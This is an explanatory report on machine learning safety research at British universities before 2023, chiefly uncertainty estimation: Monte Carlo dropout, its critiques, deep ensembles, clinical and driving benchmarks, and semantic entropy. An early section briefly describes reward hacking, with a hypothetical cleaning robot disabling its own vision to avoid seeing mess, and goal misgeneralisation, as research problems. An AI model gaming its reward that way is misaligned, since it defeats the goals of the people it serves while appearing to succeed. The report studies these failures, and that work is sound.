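# Technical machine learning safety research at British universities before 2023

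## What counted as machine learning safety research, and who did it in Britain?

Machine learning safety research studies how computer systems that learn from data go wrong, and how to prevent those failures or catch them in time. In Britain before 2023, academics at Oxford, Cambridge, University College London (UCL), Imperial College London, Edinburgh and a few other universities worked on it. Most of their groups began in statistics, computer vision, software verification, robotics or language processing, and took up safety problems as learning systems came into use in clinics and cars. Researchers at the company DeepMind and at university centres for the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, did related work and sometimes co-authored papers with these groups.

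### How learning systems work, and how they fail

Nearly all these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In the simplest kind, the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, is a row of numbers x. The network multiplies x by a table of weights W₁, adds another row of numbers b, and applies a simple non-linear function σ to each result, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It then multiplies the results by a second table of weights W₂ to get the output, σ(xW₁ + b)W₂. Deep learning stacks many such layers.

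Training sets a network's weights. In supervised learning, a programmer collects examples with known answers and defines a loss, such as the average squared gap between the network's output and the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. When the task is to choose among categories, such as breeds of dog, a last step rescales the outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers look like probabilities, but they are a poor guide to whether the network has any grounds for its answer. If someone uploads a photograph of a cat to a website that names dog breeds, the network can only answer with a dog breed, and it may give one with high confidence. This is a small case of distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use.

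In reinforcement learning, an agent (a robot, or a program playing a game) learns from the outcomes of its actions rather than from correct answers. It acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for the outcomes. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the total reward. Somebody has to choose that reward, and usually they can measure only a proxy reward, a stand-in for what they want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated this problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision, or cover the mess with something it can't see through. Both would be examples of reward hacking, in which the score on the proxy rises while performance on the true goal falls.

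British work on such failures had four main strands. Robustness means continuing to perform well when inputs are hostile or unlike the training data. Hostile inputs are usually adversarial examples, which someone has changed slightly to make the model get them wrong. Some researchers looked for such inputs and trained models to withstand them. Others tried formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input in a given set.

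Research on uncertainty aims to make a model indicate how far its answer can be trusted. It separates epistemic uncertainty, about which model is right, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty. A related aim is calibration, which Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) explained in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with a weather forecast: if a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 70% chance of rain, then it rains on 70% of such occasions. They thought calibration was harder to achieve on data unlike the training data, which is also where people most need it.

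Interpretability research tries to explain why a model gives the outputs it does. A programmer can read the instructions in ordinary software, but Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that a network's behaviour is encoded in weights that nobody wrote and that are very hard to read, and that a short patch to the code won't remove its errors.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. It can fail through reward hacking or through goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal. For example, an automated assistant might be able to book flights but book one to the wrong city.

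### Two meanings of "AI safety"

In 2016 researchers were already using the phrase "AI safety" for two rather different programmes. Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They listed five problems. Side effects and reward hacking both start from a wrong objective, as when a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its path. Scalable oversight concerns a designer who could judge the behaviour correctly but can't practically do so often. A cleaning robot, for example, cannot ask its owner about every object it might throw away. The other two problems, safe exploration and distribution shift, arise from the learning process. Safe exploration would let the robot experiment with mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

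In his 2016 Cambridge doctoral thesis, Yarin Gal used "AI safety" to cover ordinary supervised models whose errors can endanger lives. He distinguished this from other uses of the term, which he thought concentrated mostly on reinforcement learning and problems such as reward hacking. One of his examples was a doctor relying on an automated reading of a scan. Another was an assisted-driving system that mistook a white trailer for the bright sky behind it, and the crash that followed was the first fatal one involving such a system. Gal proposed having the model report its uncertainty, so that a person or a slower, better model could take over the doubtful cases.

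The two programmes addressed partly different problems. Gal took the goal as given. Everyone agrees that the car should detect the trailer, but the model sometimes fails to. Amodei and colleagues were partly concerned with objectives that lead to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. Making the model more accurate would not prevent that harm, and neither would having it report its uncertainty about an image.

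Still, Gal's distinction was sharper than the list of five problems supports. The list includes distribution shift, which his thesis explained using the cat on the dog-breed website. Amodei and colleagues also discussed supervised systems, and one defence they suggested against side effects was an agent that is uncertain about its reward function. So a researcher with good tools for measuring uncertainty could contribute on both sides of Gal's distinction.

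Specialists in formal verification used the word "safety" even more narrowly. Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford defined it as stability of a decision, in slides for the conference FedCSIS (2023) that cite a 2017 keynote on the subject. Under this definition, a trained network f makes a safe decision at an input x if it assigns every input in a surrounding region η to the same class as x. The region might hold every image within a certain distance of the original, or every version of it under a family of changes such as scratches, weather or camera angle. The definition is attractive largely because researchers can try to prove that a decision meets it. But it does not require the decision to be correct, so a network that consistently classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign across the region would meet it. Kwiatkowska presented decision safety as only one part of a larger safety assurance process.

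By 2021 the American roadmap of Hendrycks and colleagues had grouped most of this work under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Monitoring included calibration and the search for hidden behaviour, and systemic safety covered risks in how people handle a model, such as cyberattacks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) judged this scheme broader than the 2016 list because it included monitoring and systemic safety. British groups that described their work as AI safety could therefore be working on very different problems, such as proving that a scratch won't change a traffic-sign classifier's output or studying why an agent pursues the wrong goal.

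### The university groups

At Cambridge, much of the work came from the Computational and Biological Learning Lab in the Department of Engineering, where neuroscientists and machine learning researchers worked together. The neuroscientist Daniel Wolpert moved to Cambridge in 2005 and left for Columbia University in 2018, according to the Wolpert Lab's *Daniel Wolpert*. Zoubin Ghahramani came from UCL, and the University of Cambridge's *Dr Zoubin Ghahramani joins the Department* gives his starting date as January 2006. A job advertisement, *Faculty position (Cambridge)* (Eglen, 2014), named Ghahramani and Carl Rasmussen as the lab's experts in machine learning, and Rasmussen has since described himself as its head. Ghahramani's Machine Learning Group had about 30 researchers. The lab counted Bayesian methods among its strengths. These methods assign probabilities to the unknown parts of a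 model and update them as data come in, so they account for uncertainty from the start. David Krueger, who also ran a group in the lab, started instead from alignment and the risk of human extinction.

Gal took the Bayesian approach to Oxford. He had written his thesis under Ghahramani, and is best known for Monte Carlo dropout, a way to estimate an ordinary network's uncertainty that takes little computation. On 30 October 2018 he announced the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group, or OATML, on his University of Oxford page, though OATML's *Group Members* dates its first doctoral students to 2017. He called it a "general ML research group" and listed AI safety as one of its applications, along with medical analysis and computer vision. He was later a research director of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce and founded its Safeguards team, according to OATML's *Yarin Gal*.

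The Torr Vision Group, also at Oxford, is older. Philip Torr formed it in 2005 at Oxford Brookes University, a separate institution in the same city, and moved it to the University of Oxford in 2013. It usually had 25 to 30 people, according to the University of Oxford's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning*. Torr became known for methods for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, segmenting images and tracking moving objects. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Philip Torr FREng* names Five AI, a start-up that developed self-driving cars, in the title of his chair. The group's earlier interest was in vision systems that had to work on real roads. It now presents AI safety as one of its two fields, but that description is recent, and most of what it lists, such as guardrails for language models, does not reflect the group's work in 2015.

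Kwiatkowska came to machine learning from the verification of systems with random behaviour. She led the development of PRISM, a program that calculates the probability that such a system will meet its specification, and moved from Birmingham to Oxford in 2007, according to the biographical entry *Marta Kwiatkowska*. Self-driving cars gave her a reason to check neural networks. Her *Are we safe in self-driving cars?* starts from the fact that these networks perform very well for reasons nobody yet understands, but are unstable. From October 2019 she led FUN2MODEL, a five-year project on probabilistic reasoning about deep learning, with £2.4 million from the European Research Council, according to the University of Oxford's *Projects*. Her group had ties to others at Oxford, and its membership list includes Clare Lyle, a doctoral student whom she and Gal supervised together from 2018.

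Alessio Lomuscio, at Imperial, is also a verification specialist by training. He took his doctorate in 1999 in formal epistemic logic, the logic of what agents know, and spent the 2000s on automated checking of systems with many interacting agents. He dates the start of his work on machine learning models to 2015 in his own research timeline. In 2018 he received a long-term chair for work on safe and trustworthy AI, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Chair in Emerging Technologies 2018*. His group added the word "safe" to its name some years after it started verifying neural networks. It was still listed as the Verification of Autonomous Systems Lab, with robot swarms among its topics, in a 2021 conference programme, the Tommy Flowers Network's *Data Science*, and as the Safe AI Lab in a later seminar notice from Imperial College London.

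UCL's contribution came mainly from two groups that shared little beyond their basic techniques. The UCL DARK Lab, under Tim Rocktäschel, does reinforcement learning in open-ended environments without reliable reward functions, where the question of what an agent has really learned to pursue arises naturally. The Machine Reading lab, under Sebastian Riedel, worked on language. When Riedel (2014), in *Job*, advertised a research post, the stated aims did not include safety; they were to build machines that could answer questions, check facts and pass multiple-choice science exams.

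Edinburgh likewise had a robotics side and a language side. Subramanian Ramamoorthy joined the university in 2007, and his Robust Autonomy and Decisions group tried to help robots "cope with the uncertain and the unknown", according to his University of Edinburgh profile. According to his biography at GAIL, the Edinburgh centre he directs, he was also a vice president from 2017 to 2020 at Five AI, the company named in the title of Torr's chair. The language group, EdinburghNLP, is much bigger. It lists 14 core faculty and calls itself one of the largest groups of its kind in the world. It has no single leader; the University of Edinburgh's *Natural language processing and computational linguistics* lists Mirella Lapata, Ivan Titov and Shay Cohen among those who apply machine learning to language.

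Groups outside these five universities also worked on safety. At the University of Liverpool, for example, Xiaowei Huang founded the Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Laboratory, which aims for AI to have a certified guarantee wherever a failure could endanger people. Only part of each group ever worked on safety, so counting every member overstates the size of the effort.

### DeepMind, the existential-risk centres, and two rules

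Demis Hassabis co-founded the London AI company DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Queens' College's *The DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning*. The Future of Humanity Institute, a centre in Oxford's philosophy faculty, studied humanity's worst dangers and possible futures. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, according to 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*. It closed in April 2024 after what Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes as growing administrative trouble with the university. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates from 2012. Its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of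 Intelligence, also at Cambridge, studies the long-term prospects of AI and counts here as an existential-risk centre.

We need two rules to judge how much the universities contributed without these institutions, and how much of that work mattered for the most capable AI. Under the first, work is frontier-relevant if it deals with a failure we would expect in the most capable general-purpose models, or if people later used its method on such models.

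The part about expected failures has precedents. Amodei and colleagues chose problems for their relevance to the "cutting edge" of AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues concentrated on problems that greater capability should make worse, or that looked likely to get harder within the decade. Reward hacking is one example, because an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its reward dangerously. Another is the repetition of misconceptions, which Hendrycks and colleagues reported became more common as the language models of 2021 grew larger.

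Adversarial examples are harder to classify. A capable model will certainly meet hostile inputs, but academic work mostly studied changes too small for a person to notice, and a criminal trying to get malware past a detector doesn't need to make it look almost identical to a harmless program. A paper on tiny changes can pass the test for the failure it addresses even if its remedy proves useless elsewhere. Later use is judged in hindsight, so a method from 2016 can qualify even if its inventor never considered large models.

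The other rule assigns papers to institutions, which is hard because the same people worked at several. Ghahramani was at one time a Cambridge professor, chief scientist of Uber and deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre, according to his Computational and Biological Learning Lab biography. Riedel was at both UCL and Facebook AI Research by 2019, according to Lancaster University's *School of Computing and Communications Distinguished Seminar* (2019). Rocktäschel managed a team at Meta before joining Google DeepMind, according to a speaker's biography from Imperial College London.

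Job titles therefore can't be used to classify papers, so this report uses the affiliations printed on each paper. A paper counts as a university paper only if every author lists an ordinary university department and no other affiliation. It is joint if a department appears together with a company or an existential-risk centre, whether the affiliations belong to different authors or to one author with two posts. If no department appears, the paper is classed as centre or company only, even if the centre is the Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of Oxford. This rule is crude, because it doesn't show who had the idea or who paid for the computers. It also treats a professor who spends half the week at a company as purely academic if the professor lists only the university.

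## How did Bayesian methods lead British researchers to safety, and did they work?

Machine learning researchers at Cambridge had long worked with Gaussian processes, which give error bars with their predictions. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It starts by giving some probability to every curve of a chosen smoothness. Each data point then makes the curves that pass far from it less likely, and the prediction for a new input is an average over the curves, weighted by probability. The likely curves nearly coincide where there are plenty of data but spread out where there are none, which widens the error bars. Carl Rasmussen of the Cambridge lab and Christopher Williams of Edinburgh wrote a textbook on the subject, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006).

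Yarin Gal came to deep learning from this tradition. In *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), he contrasted Gaussian processes with deep networks, which usually give a single estimate, so users can't tell a sensible prediction from a random guess. This statistical problem became a safety problem in applications such as self-driving cars, where a car may have to brake based on a prediction. On the work's web page, Gal named David MacKay, who had published a Bayesian treatment of neural networks in 1992, as the greatest influence on his writing.

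Bayesian neural networks were an old idea, but the usual approximations doubled the number of parameters and took longer to train. Theorists also knew that a network with one infinitely wide layer and random weights behaves like a Gaussian process, but nobody could easily apply that result to networks of ordinary size.

### How Monte Carlo dropout works

Dropout is a way to stop a network from memorising its training data. It randomly switches off some units at each training step so that no unit depends too heavily on the others. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) argued in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that anyone who trained a network this way was already doing approximate Bayesian inference.

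Their argument starts from a distribution over weights. Write ω for all the weights in a network and D for the training data. Ordinary training picks one value of ω. A Bayesian starts instead with a prior p(ω), such as a bell curve around zero for each weight, and updates it to a posterior p(ω | D), which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction for a new input x averages over every possible network:

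p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference gets around the problem by replacing the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusting q to make it as close to the posterior as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. We don't know the posterior, but we can bring q closer to it by minimising something we can estimate:

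−∫ q(ω) log p(D | ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

The first term is small when networks drawn from q fit the data. The second is a penalty for straying from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani then chose an unusual q, which randomly sets some columns of a fixed table of weights M to zero. A network drawn from q has weights W = M · diag(z), where each entry of z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Zeroing a column has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds it, so drawing a network from q is the same as applying dropout to a network with weights M.

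With this choice, one can estimate the first term by drawing a single random pattern of zeros for each training example and computing the loss, which is exactly what dropout training does. The second term is approximately a constant times the sum of the squared weights, a penalty called weight decay that programmers often add anyway. So someone who trains with dropout and weight decay is already minimising the variational objective, for some setting of the prior and the noise level.

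The method changes only what happens after training. Normally a programmer turns dropout off, scales the weights to compensate and runs the network once. The poster *What My Deep Model Doesn't Know* (2015) gives a few lines of code that instead leave dropout on, run the network ten times, and compute the mean and variance of the outputs. For numerical predictions, the programmer also adds a constant to account for noise in the data. The method works on networks that other people have already trained. Averaging the outputs made some of these networks slightly more accurate, including an image classifier whose error fell from 7.95% to 7.71%.

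Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, asking for predictions well beyond the last measurement. An ordinary network confidently predicted a plainly wrong value. The network with Monte Carlo dropout was also wrong, but its error bars were wide. The error bars kept widening with distance from the data if the network used an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and levelled off if it used a smoother one. In another test, Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of the digit 1. Partway round, the network labelled it a 5, but the scores for different digits overlapped so much across 100 passes that the label was unreliable.

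They also compared dropout with two purpose-built Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets. Dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten, meaning it gave the most probability to what actually happened. They then used dropout in reinforcement learning. Their agent drew one random network before each action and used it to choose what to do, so it explored more where the networks' predictions differed. It reached a given reward after 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for an agent that explored by making occasional random moves.

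According to the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), the method stands out from other Bayesian methods for its Bayesian motivation, simplicity and ability to cope with large networks. But a wide spread of answers can have more than one cause.

### Noise and ignorance

Suppose a network sorts medical scans into healthy and diseased, and a technician runs 100 dropout passes on each of two scans. Every pass on scan A gives a disease probability of 0.5, while half the passes on scan B give 0 and half give 1. Both average 0.5, so a doctor who sees only the average can't tell the scans apart.

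Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For two classes it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of one class. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or p = 1. The entropy of the averaged prediction, called predictive entropy, is 1 bit for both scans. The average of the entropies of the individual passes is 1 bit for A, because every pass gives p = 0.5, and zero for B, because every pass gives p = 0 or p = 1. Subtracting this average from the predictive entropy gives the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which is how much we would learn about the answer if we were told the right weights. It is 0 for A and 1 bit for B.

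Scan A is a case of aleatoric uncertainty. The networks all give similarly uncertain predictions, perhaps because the picture is blurred, and more training data of the same kind won't help. Scan B is a case of epistemic uncertainty. Each network gives a confident prediction, but the predictions conflict, and training on labelled examples of similar scans could resolve the disagreement. Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues (2018) used a similar split in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* to pick the examples from which a model would learn most.

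Alex Kendall and Gal modelled both kinds of uncertainty in one vision system in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). Their network has a second output, σ², which estimates the noise to expect in each prediction. If the true value is y and the prediction is f(x), the loss is (y − f(x))²/2σ² + ½ log σ². A larger σ² reduces the penalty for a big error but increases the second term, so training raises σ² only where the data are noisy. Dropout passes are used to estimate the epistemic uncertainty.

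This division is valid only if the sampled networks fairly represent the networks consistent with the data. Otherwise, their disagreement doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty, even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Osband's objection

Ian Osband of DeepMind argued in a 2016 workshop paper that Monte Carlo dropout estimates risk rather than uncertainty, according to Yang and Yee's summary in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (2023). Risk is the randomness that remains when you know the odds, while uncertainty is not knowing the odds. After one head and one tail, you know very little about a coin. After a thousand of each, you can be nearly sure that it is fair, although the next flip is just as unpredictable. Any measure of epistemic uncertainty ought to shrink as the flips accumulate.

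Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the uncertainty estimated by dropout at a fixed rate can fail to shrink as data accumulates. Training minimises the average loss over the data plus a penalty on the weights. If every example appears a thousand times instead of once, the average stays the same, and so do the trained weights and the spread of predictions across dropout passes. Osband and colleagues conceded that the result was "somewhat contrived", but they showed that an agent that uses dropout to decide what to explore can make arbitrarily poor decisions, because it cannot distinguish evidence seen once from evidence seen a thousand times.

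One can see the problem in a network simple enough to solve by hand. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's original calculation for a network that just adds up K weights, dropping each with probability r. If it learns to predict numbers whose mean is ȳ, all the weights settle at the same value. When K is large, the variance of the passes is then close to

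r ȳ² / ((1 − r) K)

The formula includes the dropout rate, the size of the network and the size of the answer, but not the number of data points or how much they vary.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked this with 500 weights and 3,200 numbers averaging 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the formula gives a variance of 0.05. They measured 0.058 when the data had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 when it was 10. Raising the dropout rate to 0.5 increased the variance to more than 0.2. The dropout rate, which the programmer chooses, therefore had a far bigger effect than a tenfold change in the noise. The ȳ² term also makes a network's predictions of large quantities look less certain simply because the quantities are large, a problem Verdoja and Kyrki had run into in a robot navigation project.

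Gal, Jiri Hron and Kendall replied in 2017 with *Concrete Dropout*, a method that learns the dropout rate during training instead of fixing it in advance, so the rate can fall as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues accepted that this improved the approximation, but noted that there was no guarantee about how quickly the approximation improves or how far it ends up from exact inference.

In the original derivation, weight decay should get weaker as the dataset grows, so duplicating the data would change the trained network after all. This doesn't help in Verdoja and Kyrki's example, because weaker decay allows larger weights there, which spread the passes further apart when they should be getting closer together.

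Ghahramani himself co-wrote a critique on different grounds. *Variational Bayesian Dropout Pitfalls and Fixes* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) addressed a flaw in the derivation. Dropout puts all its probability on a limited set of weight tables, with columns at exactly zero, while a posterior normally spreads its probability smoothly and gives none to any exact value. The KL divergence between the two is then infinite, so strictly there is nothing to minimise. The paper proposed a modified divergence that avoids this problem.

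A more recent experiment supports the critics. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted curves to between 15 and 150 points with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network both gave wider error bars inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout gave error bars of nearly the same width everywhere. The networks were small and the dropout rate was fixed at 0.15, and Djupskås and colleagues did not think their results justified rejecting the method outright. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) reports similar problems. The estimates changed with the dropout rate, the length of training and the number of weights, and it was consistently difficult to identify unfamiliar inputs from them.

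Dropout is easiest to defend for tasks that depend only on how examples are ranked, and much of the practical evidence for it comes from such tasks. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), an Oxford thesis, Sebastian Farquhar found that dropout gave different examples mutual information scores within a narrow range, as Osband's criticism would suggest. He thought these scores might still be good enough for choosing the most informative example, because that requires only the correct ranking. His own method needed meaningful absolute values, so he used a different approximation.

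### Deep ensembles and dataset shift

Djupskås and colleagues also found that combining dropout networks trained from different random starting points brought the error bars closer to the Bayesian ones. Nearly a decade earlier, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) at DeepMind had used this kind of variation in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several complete networks, typically five, on the same data, each with different initial weights and a different random ordering of the examples. They averaged the networks' predictions and did not claim that the method was Bayesian. They thought fixed-rate dropout was itself better understood as an ensemble whose members share weights, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data, and a fixed dropout rate does not.

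Across ten regression datasets, ensembles had better log-likelihood on eight and dropout had lower average error on eight, though many of the gaps were small. The methods differed more clearly on unfamiliar inputs. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, dropout still classified some letters as digits with near certainty, while the ensemble's predictions were much less confident. Ensembles also improved accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five.

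Google and DeepMind researchers then ran a much larger comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). They tested trained image classifiers on pictures distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of strength. To measure calibration, they mainly grouped predictions by confidence, calculated the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. They also tested temperature scaling, a popular fix that takes little compute and rescales a network's confidence using held-out data that resemble the training data.

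Calibration got worse for every method as the distortions grew. On ImageNet, the median gap between confidence and accuracy across distortions was 10.2 percentage points for an ordinary network, 7.2 with temperature scaling, 4.3 with dropout and 3.2 with an ensemble of ten. The ensemble's lead over dropout was larger under harsher distortions, with an upper-quartile gap of 5.3 points against 10.9. Temperature scaling did well on undistorted images but fell behind on distorted ones, so good calibration before a distribution shift was a poor guide to calibration after it.

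On distorted ImageNet pictures, dropout brought the network's confidence closer to its accuracy but made its probabilities slightly worse overall, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and what turned out to be true, so it reflects accuracy as well as calibration, and lower is better. The median was 0.754 for dropout, 0.733 for the ordinary network and 0.667 for the ensemble.

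Ensembles didn't always perform best. On data about clicks on online advertisements, dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once the researchers had scrambled more than 60% of the categorical features. Even the best method could be overconfident. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed known and unknown classes, it was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more. Ensembles also need more computing and storage, since a user must train and store every member, but Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

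### Oxford's tests on eyes and cars

Gal had used the examples of a medical scan and a self-driving car to explain what he meant by AI safety, and his Oxford group later built a benchmark around each. Academics had mostly compared Bayesian methods on small numerical datasets with 4 to 16 inputs per example. Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) thought this was distorting the field. Their paper, *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, offered the more realistic task of finding a sight-threatening eye disease in photographs of the retina.

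Filos and colleagues had 35,126 images for training and 53,576 for testing, and they trained nine networks per method. Each method diagnosed every eye and ranked its diagnoses by predictive entropy or a similar score. The researchers then referred the most uncertain cases to a hypothetical specialist. To test distribution shift, they used photographs taken in India with different equipment and a different patient population. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses among the cases not referred.

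| Method | Original data, keeps all | Original data, keeps half | Indian data, keeps all | Indian data, keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 92.4 | 79.4 | 87.1 |
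| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.8 | 76.9 | 76.9 |

This is probably the best evidence that Monte Carlo dropout can be useful. The first and third rows come from the same trained networks, which Filos and colleagues ran once with dropout off, for the ordinary result, and 100 times with dropout on. With half the cases referred, the ordinary network's probabilities raised accuracy by about two points and the dropout passes raised it by nearly seven. Dropout also beat mean-field variational inference, which learns a separate mean and spread for each weight. One ranking based on older benchmarks had put dropout second to last, well behind mean-field variational inference.

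Only 19.2% of the test images showed the disease at the relevant stage, so a program that called every eye healthy would have been right 80.8% of the time. Few hospitals could send half of all patients to a specialist. On the Indian photographs, dropout with half the cases referred did no better than it had on the original photographs with no referrals. The best results came from combining dropout with an ensemble, which gives up much of dropout's computational advantage.

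The design also avoids Osband's objection, because referral requires only a ranking and predictive entropy treats scans A and B alike. That is reasonable for a clinic, where a doctor should see both, but it means the benchmark doesn't test whether dropout can separate ignorance from noise. Gal had helped devise a remedy, which was to learn the dropout rate, but Filos and colleagues fixed the rate at 0.2 and left learning it for future work.

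For the driving benchmark, Gal's group worked with researchers at Berkeley and relied mainly on ensembles. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) trained several networks to imitate an expert driver. Each network estimates how likely the expert would be to take a planned path in a given scene. The system can then rank paths by their lowest score from any network or by their average score, and choose the highest-ranked path. If it uses the lowest score, one network that gives a path into oncoming traffic almost no chance is enough to rule that path out, even if two others score it highly.

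They trained this planner and several competitors in one simulated town, then tested them on roads unlike any in the training data. Earlier systems had scored almost 100% in a second, similar town. On roundabouts, the best of them reached its destination without an infraction in 20% of runs, compared with 42% for the worst-case planner. On hills, the averaging version succeeded in 97.5% of runs, compared with 75% for the best baseline. Disagreement between the networks also helped predict crashes four seconds ahead, while the score from a leading single-network planner did not.

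The car failed on most roundabouts, and Filos and colleagues wrote that even their best results fell short of what safety required. They added a version that hands control to an expert when disagreement passes a threshold, and learns from what the expert does. It improved with more demonstrations, though they warned that it needed many and could forget what it had learned earlier. Their results suggest that a measure of uncertainty is most useful when an expert is available to take over.

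### Doing it in one pass

Dropout and ensembles need several passes for every answer, which is a problem for a car that has to react immediately. Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales at Cambridge tried to get the same information from a single pass. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), they trained a network to output a whole distribution over possible class probabilities. This distribution would be a narrow peak at 0.5 for scan A, but flat for an unfamiliar scan, because any probability might be the right one. To teach the network when to output a flat distribution, they had to include unfamiliar examples in training, which meant guessing in advance what unfamiliar inputs would look like.

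Joost van Amersfoort, Lewis Smith, Yee Whye Teh and Gal at Oxford instead used distance to detect unfamiliar inputs in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). Their network turned each input into a list of numbers, and they measured how far that list lay from the centre of each known class. An input far from every centre is probably unfamiliar. This fails if the network gives a strange picture the same numbers as an ordinary one, so they added a training penalty that keeps the numbers sensitive to changes in the input.

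### From image labels to the meaning of answers

Uncertainty is harder to measure in language models than in classifiers, because a classifier chooses from a fixed list, while a language model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France ten times and gets five different sentences, twice each, all naming Paris. If each distinct sentence counts as a separate answer, the entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which makes the model look very uncertain even though it gave the same answer every time.

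In *Semantic Uncertainty*, written in 2022, Lorenz Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed measuring entropy over the meanings of a model's answers. They sampled several answers to the same question, then used a second, smaller language model to compare them in pairs and judge whether each implied the other in the context of the question. Answers that imply each other, such as "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", go into one cluster. They then added up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and calculated the entropy of the totals. With only those two answers, there is one cluster and the semantic entropy is zero. If eight of ten equally likely answers meant Paris and the other two meant Lyon, it would be about 0.72 bits.

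Like Monte Carlo dropout, semantic entropy treats disagreement between samples as a sign of doubt, but it compares different answers from one network instead of different networks. It therefore corresponds to predictive entropy and can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty in scans A and B. For example, a request to name any French city would produce high semantic entropy even if the model could list them all.

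Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Kuhn and Gal tested the method more widely in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, published in *Nature* in June 2024. They used it to predict which answers were wrong, on questions that included general knowledge, biomedicine and school mathematics. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would give 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for plain entropy over word sequences. For models whose probabilities aren't available, researchers can estimate semantic entropy by counting the answers in each cluster.

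The researchers claimed only that semantic entropy detects confabulations, meaning wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in all ten of ten attempts, the semantic entropy is zero and the method misses the error.

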